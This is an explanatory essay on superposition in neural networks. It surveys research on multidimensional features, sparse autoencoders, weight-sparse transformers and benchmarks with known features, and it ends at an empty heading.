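
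Moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer changed later activations little near each of the seven days and much more in between, which suggests seven separate states. When a prompt gave two days equal weight, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's ray rather than around the circle towards the other day. This fits Olah's idea that distance from the centre represents intensity.

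Gupta and colleagues caution that names of days are discrete to begin with, so a concept such as colour might behave differently. They add that researchers don't yet fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. Still, on this evidence, the best-known multidimensional feature fails Olah's test for continuity.

One could then describe the plane as seven one-dimensional features in superposition. Suppose the days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon with radius 1. When Tuesday is active, the reading is 1 along Tuesday's direction, cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62 along its neighbours' directions, and lower along the others. A ReLU with an offset of −0.62 removes every reading except Tuesday's. Usually only one day is active at a time, so this description works as well as treating the plane as one two-dimensional feature.

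However, a list of seven unrelated days would omit that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. It is less clear whether the model uses that fact. The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that the plane encodes the day, but they don't show that the model adds two days by moving around it. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and co-authors in which cyclic concepts lie on a circle that the model doesn't use for the calculation.

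### Curves and blocks

Other concepts are better candidates for continuous features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B while varying an age, a temperature or a colour in the prompt. The points lay along curves and curved surfaces, known generally as manifolds, with similar meanings close together. They also cite work by Gurnee and co-authors in which quantities that can keep growing lie along a curve with two ends rather than a loop.

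Bhalla and colleagues also report that the model's output changes smoothly as they move an activation from one value to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. This is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems, because Gupta and colleagues found that moving the weekday activation changed the output smoothly near the end of the model but in steps at an early layer.

If a model does have continuous features, a dictionary of single directions can represent them in two ways. It can capture the whole manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that span the subspace containing it. Or it can tile the manifold, with each latent responding to one stretch of it. On a ring, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly if two may be active at once. If only one may be active, the dictionary has to tile. With n evenly spaced latents and points spread evenly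 around the ring, the average share of squared length that it fails to rebuild is

1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

This is 18% for four latents, 5% for eight and 1.3% for sixteen. Adding latents always lowers the percentage, but no particular number of latents is the correct count of features in the ring.

Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two arrangements in practice, which they call dilution. Many redundant latents are active, some specific to a stretch of the manifold and some not. They also trained sparse autoencoders with 512 latents on artificial data in 128 dimensions, made by adding known manifolds together. Small groups of latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active at a time, and less well with fewer or more. So the number of latents a researcher allows to be active affects whether a manifold appears as one compact group or as many pieces.

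An obvious remedy is to make the subspace the unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. Their methods allow only a few blocks to be active but put no sparsity constraint on the coordinates within an active block. If block g has directions D_g and coordinates z_g, its contribution to the activation is z_gD_g. For any rotation Q,

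z_gD_g = (z_gQᵀ)(QD_g)

so rotating the directions and coordinates together changes nothing. The methods decide which blocks are active from the length of z_g, which rotation also leaves alone. The particular directions inside a block are therefore arbitrary, and only the subspace counts.

On artificial sums of known manifolds, the three versions of this method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test favoured the method, because the data came from the same model that the method assumes. On DINOv3, a vision model, the blocks gave a shorter description of the activations than single directions did, and the concepts they found usually had two to four dimensions.

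Fel and colleagues found that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous manifold of curves. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had used these neurons to illustrate one of their definitions of a feature, a property that large networks reliably give a neuron. If Fel and colleagues are right, each of those neurons samples part of a single feature, and the number of neurons is a poor guide to the number of features.

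Blocks still require a choice of size. Larger blocks always improve the reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues had to use description length to choose one. They also present the sum of manifolds as a hypothesis about activations.

### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of a definitive list more directly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no other equally good set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Most of their tests used eight sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

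"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called stitching. The reconstruction error should fall if a latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if it duplicates something already there, because the dictionary then adds the same thing twice. The cosine similarity between the new latent and its closest match in the smaller dictionary roughly predicted which would happen (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Below about 0.7, adding the latent usually reduced the error.

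Adding all the latents below this threshold from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one cut the error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Using the larger dictionary instead cut the error by 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest presumably comes from more precisely representing what the smaller dictionary already captured.

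This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, but not that every dictionary must be. However, the last doubling tested, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, still reduced the error by about 6%.

One test of whether latents are atomic used a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the latents of the first. It was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in one large dictionary from about four of its own 2,304 latents, and it explained 55% of their variance. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model could pick the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

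Leask and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries contain many combinations, like "blue square" in their example. Their finding that the parts resembled latents in smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2 supports this conclusion. But 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and the test covers only the dictionary's geometry. Related features can have overlapping directions without being made of one another, as "December" and "Christmas" did in Prieto and colleagues' word experiment. "Einstein" might overlap with "scientist" simply because the two are related. Showing that "Einstein" is a combination would require evidence that the model uses its parts separately.

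A high match rate between dictionaries does not establish that the list of features is unique. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close, but a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is too loose to show that the dictionaries contain the same directions. For example, if eight latents are spaced evenly around a ring and a second set of eight lies exactly between them, every latent in one set has a match in the other with a similarity of 0.92, although the two sets have no direction in common.

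### Differences between training runs

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so training one again with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Shi and colleagues list this instability among the documented failures of methods for recovering features. It is a serious problem if the aim is to identify the model's own directions, because at most one of two different dictionaries can be right.

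Bhalla and colleagues offer a less damaging explanation. If a concept lies on a manifold, many different sets of latents can tile it equally well, and the random seed may determine which set training finds. In the ring example, both sets of eight latents give the same average error and span the same plane. Their explanation therefore predicts that training runs with different seeds will find the same subspace even when they find different directions. Blocks like those Fel and colleagues use allow for this by design, since rotating the directions within a block makes no difference.

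Engels and colleagues have a related result, but across layers rather than seeds. They used a cluster of latents to find the weekday plane in layer 8 of Mistral, then used that plane to intervene on layer 6, where it worked slightly better than in layer 8. A plane they fitted directly to layer 8's activations on the weekday prompts had almost no effect in layer 6. The cluster apparently captured something more stable across layers than the direct fit did.

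To test whether manifolds explain the instability across seeds, one could train several dictionaries with different seeds and compare the angles between matching subspaces as well as between matching latents. If the latents differ but the subspaces agree, individual directions were a poor choice of unit. If the subspaces also differ, manifolds don't explain the instability. Instability in a one-dimensional feature still counts against the dictionary, because the feature has no larger subspace in which its direction could rotate.

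### What "all features" could mean

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. "All features" then means all the units that a particular method identifies at a particular level of detail.

For some purposes this does no harm. The nine coloured shapes can be converted back into colours and shapes by adding up entries, and both sets of eight latents on the ring describe the same plane. Whether moving the activation within this plane changes the model's answer doesn't depend on which set one uses.

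It does matter for the original plan of checking features one by one. Someone searching the nine-entry list for "red" will not find it, even if the network uses red as a variable. A more useful standard of completeness would require that anyone can work out from the listed units every property of the activations that the network's later layers depend on. Dictionaries with different numbers of entries could all meet that standard, but checking it requires knowing what the later layers do with the activations.

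## Models trained to have no superposition

One way to get an unambiguous list of features is to train a model in which every feature has its own neuron. A layer meets this standard if it has a privileged basis, each feature direction lies along the axis of a different neuron, and the layer's activations contain nothing else that later layers use.

Elhage and colleagues define superposition using the matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions. A layer has superposition if WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between those directions, has no inverse. This happens exactly when the directions are linearly dependent, as they must be when there are more features than dimensions. They call a layer basis-aligned if every direction lies along a neuron's axis. Giving each feature its own neuron requires both linear independence and basis alignment. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)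 are linearly independent, but the first neuron responds to both features. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) share the first neuron even though they are basis-aligned.

A layer in which each neuron represents one feature trivially meets both parts of the 2022 definition, because listing its neurons lists its features and its activations are already unfolded.

The standard covers a whole model only if it holds everywhere the model stores information. This is a problem for transformers, because features would still overlap in the residual stream even if every neuron were monosemantic. That overlap might be acceptable if every feature also had a neuron somewhere, since the list of features would still be complete. But attention layers move information between positions without passing it through a neuron, so some features might never have one.

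### Neurons that only look monosemantic

A neuron that seems to have one meaning may also represent other features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. Each neuron represented a single feature when every feature was always present, but many features when each was present one time in a thousand. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, so anyone who labels neurons by their strongest activations will miss the secondary ones.

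Some of these networks used what Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), and the network would multiply the result by 1/2 to estimate |x₁| and by 2 to estimate |x₂|.

| Input | Neuron's activation | Contribution to \|x₁\| | Contribution to \|x₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

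Another neuron cancels the large error in the first row. The neuron in the table responds four times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, so it looks like a detector for x₁, although the network also uses it for x₂.

A convincing check would therefore have to cover weak activations too. One could replace each neuron's activation with the value its label predicts and see whether the model performs worse, which would mean the labels are incomplete.

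### Penalising activations

Elhage and colleagues found superposition easy to remove in toy models. They suggest adding an L1 penalty, λ‖h‖₁, to the loss, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations and λ is a constant. The penalty raises the reconstruction loss. They say it removes features below some threshold of importance, especially those that don't line up with a neuron.

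A rough calculation shows why. Take a feature with importance I that is present with probability p, has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and has a direction w of length 1. If features rarely occur together and the network can rebuild this one perfectly, representing it saves about Ip/3 in reconstruction error and costs λp‖w‖₁/2 in penalty. It is therefore worth representing only if

I > 1.5λ‖w‖₁

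The probability p cancels, so under these assumptions the threshold doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. The threshold does rise with ‖w‖₁, which is 1 for a direction along one neuron's axis and 2 for a direction spread evenly over four neurons, so the spread-out feature has to be twice as important to survive.

The same calculation shows that two features pointing in opposite directions along one neuron's axis incur the same penalty as two features with a neuron each. The penalty encourages features to line up with neurons, but it eliminates such pairs only when λ is large enough to make the network drop features altogether.

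To measure what a layer would lose without superposition, Shi and colleagues define a "superposition benefit", which compares the layer's reconstruction with the best one of the same width that uses only directions at right angles. In the earlier example with h = f₁ − f₂ and p = 0.01, the ReLU decoder has an average squared error of 0.0001 for each feature, or 0.0002 in total. Without overlap, a single dimension can store f₁ perfectly, but f₂ can only be estimated by its average, so the total error is 0.0099, about fifty times larger.

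In this example, one extra neuron would remove the error. More generally, Elhage and colleagues argued that a network with superposition and n neurons probably performs like a much larger network with kn monosemantic neurons. They did not know k, but they expected it to be large for language models, which have many rare features. They also did not expect scale alone to remove superposition. As a model grows, any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron, but there may always be a long tail of less important features that share neurons.

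### Compute instead of neurons

Elhage and colleagues also gave a reason why removing superposition might be less of a drawback than this suggests. Adding neurons is a problem mostly because they require computation, and an ordinary layer computes every neuron on every input, including the many that turn out to be inactive. If a model could skip the inactive ones, it could have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

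Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid running neurons that an input doesn't need. They divide neurons into blocks, called experts, and use only a few blocks for each input. For example, neurons that deal with German need not run on French text. If only one block in k runs, the model can have k times as many neurons for a similar amount of computation.

Elhage and colleagues then consider the ideal case, in which a model uses compute only for active neurons. Suppose one neuron represents two independent features, each present on 1% of inputs. The neuron is active on 1.99% of inputs. Two separate neurons would each be active on 1%, for a total of 2%. Sharing saves compute only when both features are present, which is also when interference does harm, so there is almost no reason to share. In their preliminary calculations, superposition was not optimal in this case, although it came close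 in the limit.

They called the ideal case "likely too optimistic". A real mixture-of-experts model has to switch neurons on and off in blocks, so it saves computation only if features that occur together are in the same block. The model also has to store all the extra neurons. The argument also applies only to neurons, because all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, so adding experts puts more features into a space of the same size. It therefore makes it plausible that competitive models could have monosemantic neurons, but not that they could be free of superposition everywhere.

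### Toy models with neurons to spare

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested what happens when a layer has more neurons than features. They created 512 artificial features, each present on one input in 64, and used a fixed random matrix to compress them into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the original features. To score each neuron, they activated the features one at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

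Training runs with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, 5 had two, and the other 4 had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. So in this setting, monosemantic neurons did not increase the loss, but ordinary training doesn't always produce them.

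The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference, as in the 2022 toy model. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron fired, so there was nothing to learn from, but the biases slowly moved toward zero until neurons began to fire. All learning rates then produced mostly monosemantic neurons at about the same loss. An L1 penalty on the neurons' activations could do about as well if they chose its strength carefully.

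Even these models did not quite meet the standard, because each still had 65 neurons that responded to almost every feature. That is one more than the number of inputs. Models with 32 inputs had 33 such neurons, and models with 128 had about 130. Jermyn and colleagues found that together these neurons slightly raise every output in proportion to the feature's apparent strength, which improves the network's estimates when it is uncertain whether a feature is present. This is a linear operation on the inputs, so it needs about as many neurons as there are inputs. The leftover neurons turned out to be harmless in this toy model, but establishing that took a separate analysis.

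Jermyn and colleagues knew there were 512 features, so they could also compare that number with the number of neurons. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, starting from negative offsets gave more monosemantic neurons but a slightly higher loss. With more neurons than features, it gave a slightly lower loss. Nobody can run this comparison on a language model, because the number of features is unknown.

More neurons also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this computation by randomly removing connections, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same computation. The advantage of extra neurons depends on features being sparse. Once about twice as many features were active on average as there were inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

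These experiments use a single hidden layer whose input is already in superposition, because it represents 512 features in 64 dimensions. In another version, the network also had to compress its output into 64 dimensions, much as a transformer layer does when it writes to the residual stream. It still learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. This is good evidence that a layer with enough neurons can separate the features in its input, but the features are still in superposition in the layer's input and output.

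### Softmax linear units

Anthropic researchers had already tried to reduce superposition in language models before the toy model paper appeared. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity that neurons apply to their inputs. Their replacement, SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share, so strongly activated neurons suppress the others. This shrinks features spread over many neurons while mostly preserving those concentrated on one.

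Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers restored the performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, after SoLU. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

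They came to suspect that the normalisation had brought superposition back. The table shows how this could happen in a four-neuron layer, comparing a feature on one neuron with a feature of equal length spread over all four. The normalisation here subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

| Feature | Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
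| Spread over four | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out feature to less than a third of its length, but the normalisation restores it exactly before the rest of the network receives it. The researchers interpreted the activations before normalisation, where this feature looks like weak noise.

Elhage and colleagues report theoretical and empirical evidence that SoLU does hide some features in this way, which may make them harder to interpret. They still consider SoLU a net gain because it increased the number of neurons they could understand. *Interpretability isn't free*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes their suspicion that many features outside the neurons are "essential to the loss", and concludes that the core of the problem may be unsolvable. Results from one activation function are weak evidence for that conclusion. But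 the experiment does show that the share of interpretable neurons is a poor measure of whether superposition is gone, because that share can rise while the model still depends on features that no neuron represents cleanly.

### Weight-sparse transformers

SoLU and L1 penalties act on activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. They also limited activations at most points in the network, so that about a quarter were nonzero.

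Sparse weights discourage superposition because a neuron needs ten nonzero weights to read a feature spread over ten channels (coordinates) of the residual stream, but only one to read a feature that has its own channel. The constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the choice of axes is no longer arbitrary.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) that could reach a chosen accuracy with every other node fixed at its average value. They defined the circuit's size as the number of nonzero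 weights connecting the remaining nodes, and averaged this number over the 20 tasks.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with similar overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records which kind of mark it was. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind. When the researchers removed the small circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks dropped sharply.

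Researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Because the average falls as the text gets longer, they predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat ones, and it did.

#### Reduced but not gone

Gao and colleagues do not claim to have removed superposition. They write that concepts, especially in the more complex tasks, are often still "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", though much less than in dense models. In the string circuit, only some nodes had a single meaning across all the training data. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may help any model, or that their models are still too narrow.

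Circuit size is also an indirect measure of superposition. A node with five meanings can be part of a small circuit for each of five tasks, and studying one task at a time would not reveal that the node has several meanings. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The other 32 may serve the same features in other contexts, or different features.

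The circuits also don't fully pass a test like the one proposed above for hidden features. If two activation values supposedly mean the same thing, swapping one for the other should not change the result. Gao and colleagues found that this held for some tasks but not all. Some nodes carry extra information in the size of their activation, which is not necessarily superposition. The bracket counter, for example, uses different sizes to represent different depths.

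*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work by testing whether single weights have meanings of their own. A weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining it on one task may not be enough. The experiments covered one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, far more than in the dense ones. The share of all weights with an explanation is higher still, because a weight of zero just means there is no connection. But interpreting a substantial share of the nonzero weights still falls well short of a standard that has to cover every feature.

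#### The cost in capability

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

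Sparse models are inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. So a sparse model that needs a tenth as many operations as a dense one might still take longer to run. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but they also think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

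This also weakens the argument that models should be able to have a neuron for every feature if they compute only the active neurons. On current chips, skipping individual neurons reduces running time much less than it reduces the number of operations. Skipping whole blocks, as mixture-of-experts models do, suits the hardware better. Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights.

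Whether superposition can be removed without losing capability therefore depends on what is held fixed. At a fixed width, removing it greatly reduces capability when there are many useful, rare features. At a fixed loss, Jermyn and colleagues' toy models and the weight-sparse transformers both seem to have less superposition than comparable models, but they need extra neurons or far more computation. None of these experiments shows a language model with less superposition at the same loss and with the same amount of computation. SoLU seemed to come close, but its designers found evidence that features were still hidden in superposition.

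### Hybrid approaches

Since removing all superposition substantially increases a model's loss, one could remove some of it and then search for the remaining feature directions. According to the 2022 argument for this hybrid approach, a small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss. If the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, a reduction one tenth as large increases the loss by one hundredth as much.

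This argument shows only that a small reduction in superposition would do little harm to performance, not that it would make the directions noticeably easier to find. It also assumes that the amount of superposition can change smoothly, but features in the toy models often switched abruptly between sharing a dimension and having their own. A feature might need its own dimension before it became any easier to find.

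Gao and colleagues tried another combination, which leaves the original dense model unchanged. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every block of neurons. A bridge encodes the dense activations as sparse ones by applying a linear map and then keeping only the largest values. A second linear map translates back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when one model runs up to some layer and the other runs from there on.

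This is close to a literal version of unfolding. To test it, the researchers picked a channel in the sparse model that recorded the kind of quotation mark, changed its value, and translated the change back into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect.

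Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose the channels by hand, and two successful interventions on a four-layer model don't show that the dense model carries out the same steps as the sparse one. Bridges also bring back the problem of hidden information, because the dense model may contain features that the translation leaves out.

### What a weak but clean model would provide

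Training a model that fully met the standard but was much weaker than current models would solve superposition under the 2022 definition, but only for that model. Elhage and colleagues thought that even a weak model of this kind would be valuable for research. Researchers could compare its known features with what they find in ordinary models.

How useful this is depends on how much sparse and dense models have in common. Gao and colleagues found some encouraging evidence. As they had predicted from the bracket circuit, long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also tended to do badly at predicting the same tokens, with a correlation comparable to that between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But this evidence is about behaviour, and models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Attention tends to average over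 the text in any transformer, so long lists might mislead models with very different bracket circuits.

Gao and colleagues also propose building a sparse counterpart of an advanced model for a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusing a request. This would need much less computation than covering everything the model can do, and they think it could help make the case that a model is safe. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that claims about safety need explanations that hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. A sparse model trained only on known examples of deception could miss forms of deception that those examples don't cover.

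A weak model is also likely to have fewer features. The L1 penalty removed superposition largely by making the network drop its less important features. A list of the remaining features would be complete for that network, but it would omit the dropped ones, which a stronger model might still represent and use.

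## Sparse dictionaries fitted after training

Researchers can also leave a model unchanged and search its activations for feature directions. Anthropic turned to this approach after trying to train language models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that individual neurons, surprisingly, still responded to several things even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, a constraint that eliminates superposition.

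They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three words, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. So the usual loss for language models can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Researchers fit dictionaries by minimising squared error, which need not have this effect.

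### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for fitting a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations collected from the larger one. Let h be an activation vector of m numbers, and suppose the dictionary has n latents, where n is usually larger than m. The encoder gives each latent a value:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

Row j of the matrix E is the pattern that latent j responds to. The vectors b and c are learned offsets, and a negative entry in c keeps a latent at zero unless its pattern matches strongly. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

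ĥ = Dz + b

Column j of D is latent j's direction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that pushes most latents to zero. Researchers keep every column of D at length 1 because otherwise training could halve the values in z and double the columns of D, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

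Ideally, the columns of D are the model's feature directions and z contains its feature values. But the loss has no term for the model's features or for what later layers do with h.

The penalty also makes the latents' values too low. Suppose h is a single feature with value a, and one latent has exactly the right direction. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2 rather than at z = a. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect in a toy model by refitting the values while keeping the same latents active, which raised the values by 22.5%.

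Newer designs drop the L1 penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets values below it to zero.

All these encoders apply one linear map and a simple nonlinearity, which makes them weak decoders in the sense used earlier. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak decoder deliberately, because they worried that stronger methods, which solve an optimisation problem for each activation, might recover features that the model's next layer could not extract.

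### The 2023 demonstration

"Towards Monosemanticity" was an early, detailed demonstration of the method on a language model, published shortly after a manuscript by Cunningham and co-authors on the same approach. The model was a small transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and closely studied one with 4,096 latents.

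"Towards Monosemanticity" argues that the typical latent is easier to interpret than a neuron, and that several latents it examines in detail have specific causal effects and match no neuron. It takes no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. However, it reports similar latents in different models and treats this as some evidence that features exist beyond any one model.

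They also set out what would make a dictionary useful. One should be able to describe when each latent is active across varied data and how it affects later layers, and the two descriptions should agree. Together, the latents should account for a large part of what the layer does. The authors spent "quite some time" looking for one number that would track progress towards these demanding criteria, but didn't find a satisfactory one.

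### The usual scores

Researchers have since relied on several partial scores:

- **Explained variance.** This is R² for the whole activation vector, so 1 means perfect reconstruction.
- **L0.** This is the average number of active latents. A dictionary with a lower L0 at the same explained variance gives a sparser description.
- **Loss after substitution.** Researchers replace h with ĥ, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text.
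- **Label accuracy.** A language model writes a description of a latent after seeing texts that activate it. Another copy reads the description and predicts which new texts will activate the latent.

The percentage of loss a dictionary recovers depends on the baseline. Suppose a model's normal loss is 3.0, and replacing h with the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 3.1. If replacing h with its average raises the loss to 5.0, the dictionary recovers 95% of the difference between 3.0 and 5.0. If the baseline instead replaces h with zeros and the loss rises to 9.0, the same dictionary recovers 98%.

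None of these scores measures identification, the third level on Shi and colleagues' scale. Explained variance and loss after substitution depend on the sum of all the active latents, which can be perfect while every direction is wrong, as in the dictionary of sixteen coloured shapes. Label accuracy applies to single latents, but it tests only whether the label predicts when the latent fires, so a latent for "red triangle" would easily pass.

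The scores also differ in precision. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four autoencoders that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four autoencoders. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and reconstruction scores are among the least informative about individual directions.

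### Tests with known features

Measuring identification directly requires activations whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by choosing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and adding together about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the number of features and the typical number active at once. Neither number is known for a language model.

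When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (the last described below) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK found 99.9% of the directions on the same data, so the activations must contain enough information to identify the features, and the other three designs failed because of how they were trained.

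In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the features they found were the most common ones. This is a problem for a standard that requires every feature, because representing a rare feature does little to reduce the average error in training.

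These artificial activations may be harder to decompose than real ones in one respect, because their features may interfere more. Two random directions in m dimensions overlap by about 1/√m, so k active features together cause interference of roughly √(k/m) times the size of one feature. This ratio is 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions, but would be 0.26 if a model with 2,304 dimensions had 160 active features in random directions. The test also leaves out the correlations between real features.

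*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations closer to what researchers expect in language models. The activations contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are more common than others, some tend to occur together, and two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a general one is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, because they expect that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

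None of the designs tested recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka design matched them best, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, achieved better reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between features, but it did not learn the features themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same artificial activations and got a different ranking. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, came first and Matryoshka last. With up to 100 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka, although Matryoshka explained 84% of the variance. The two studies used different training settings and scored recovery differently, so neither result refutes the other. In both studies, though,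 some designs reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly. The disagreement about Matryoshka makes it hard to rank the designs.

### Random dictionaries as controls

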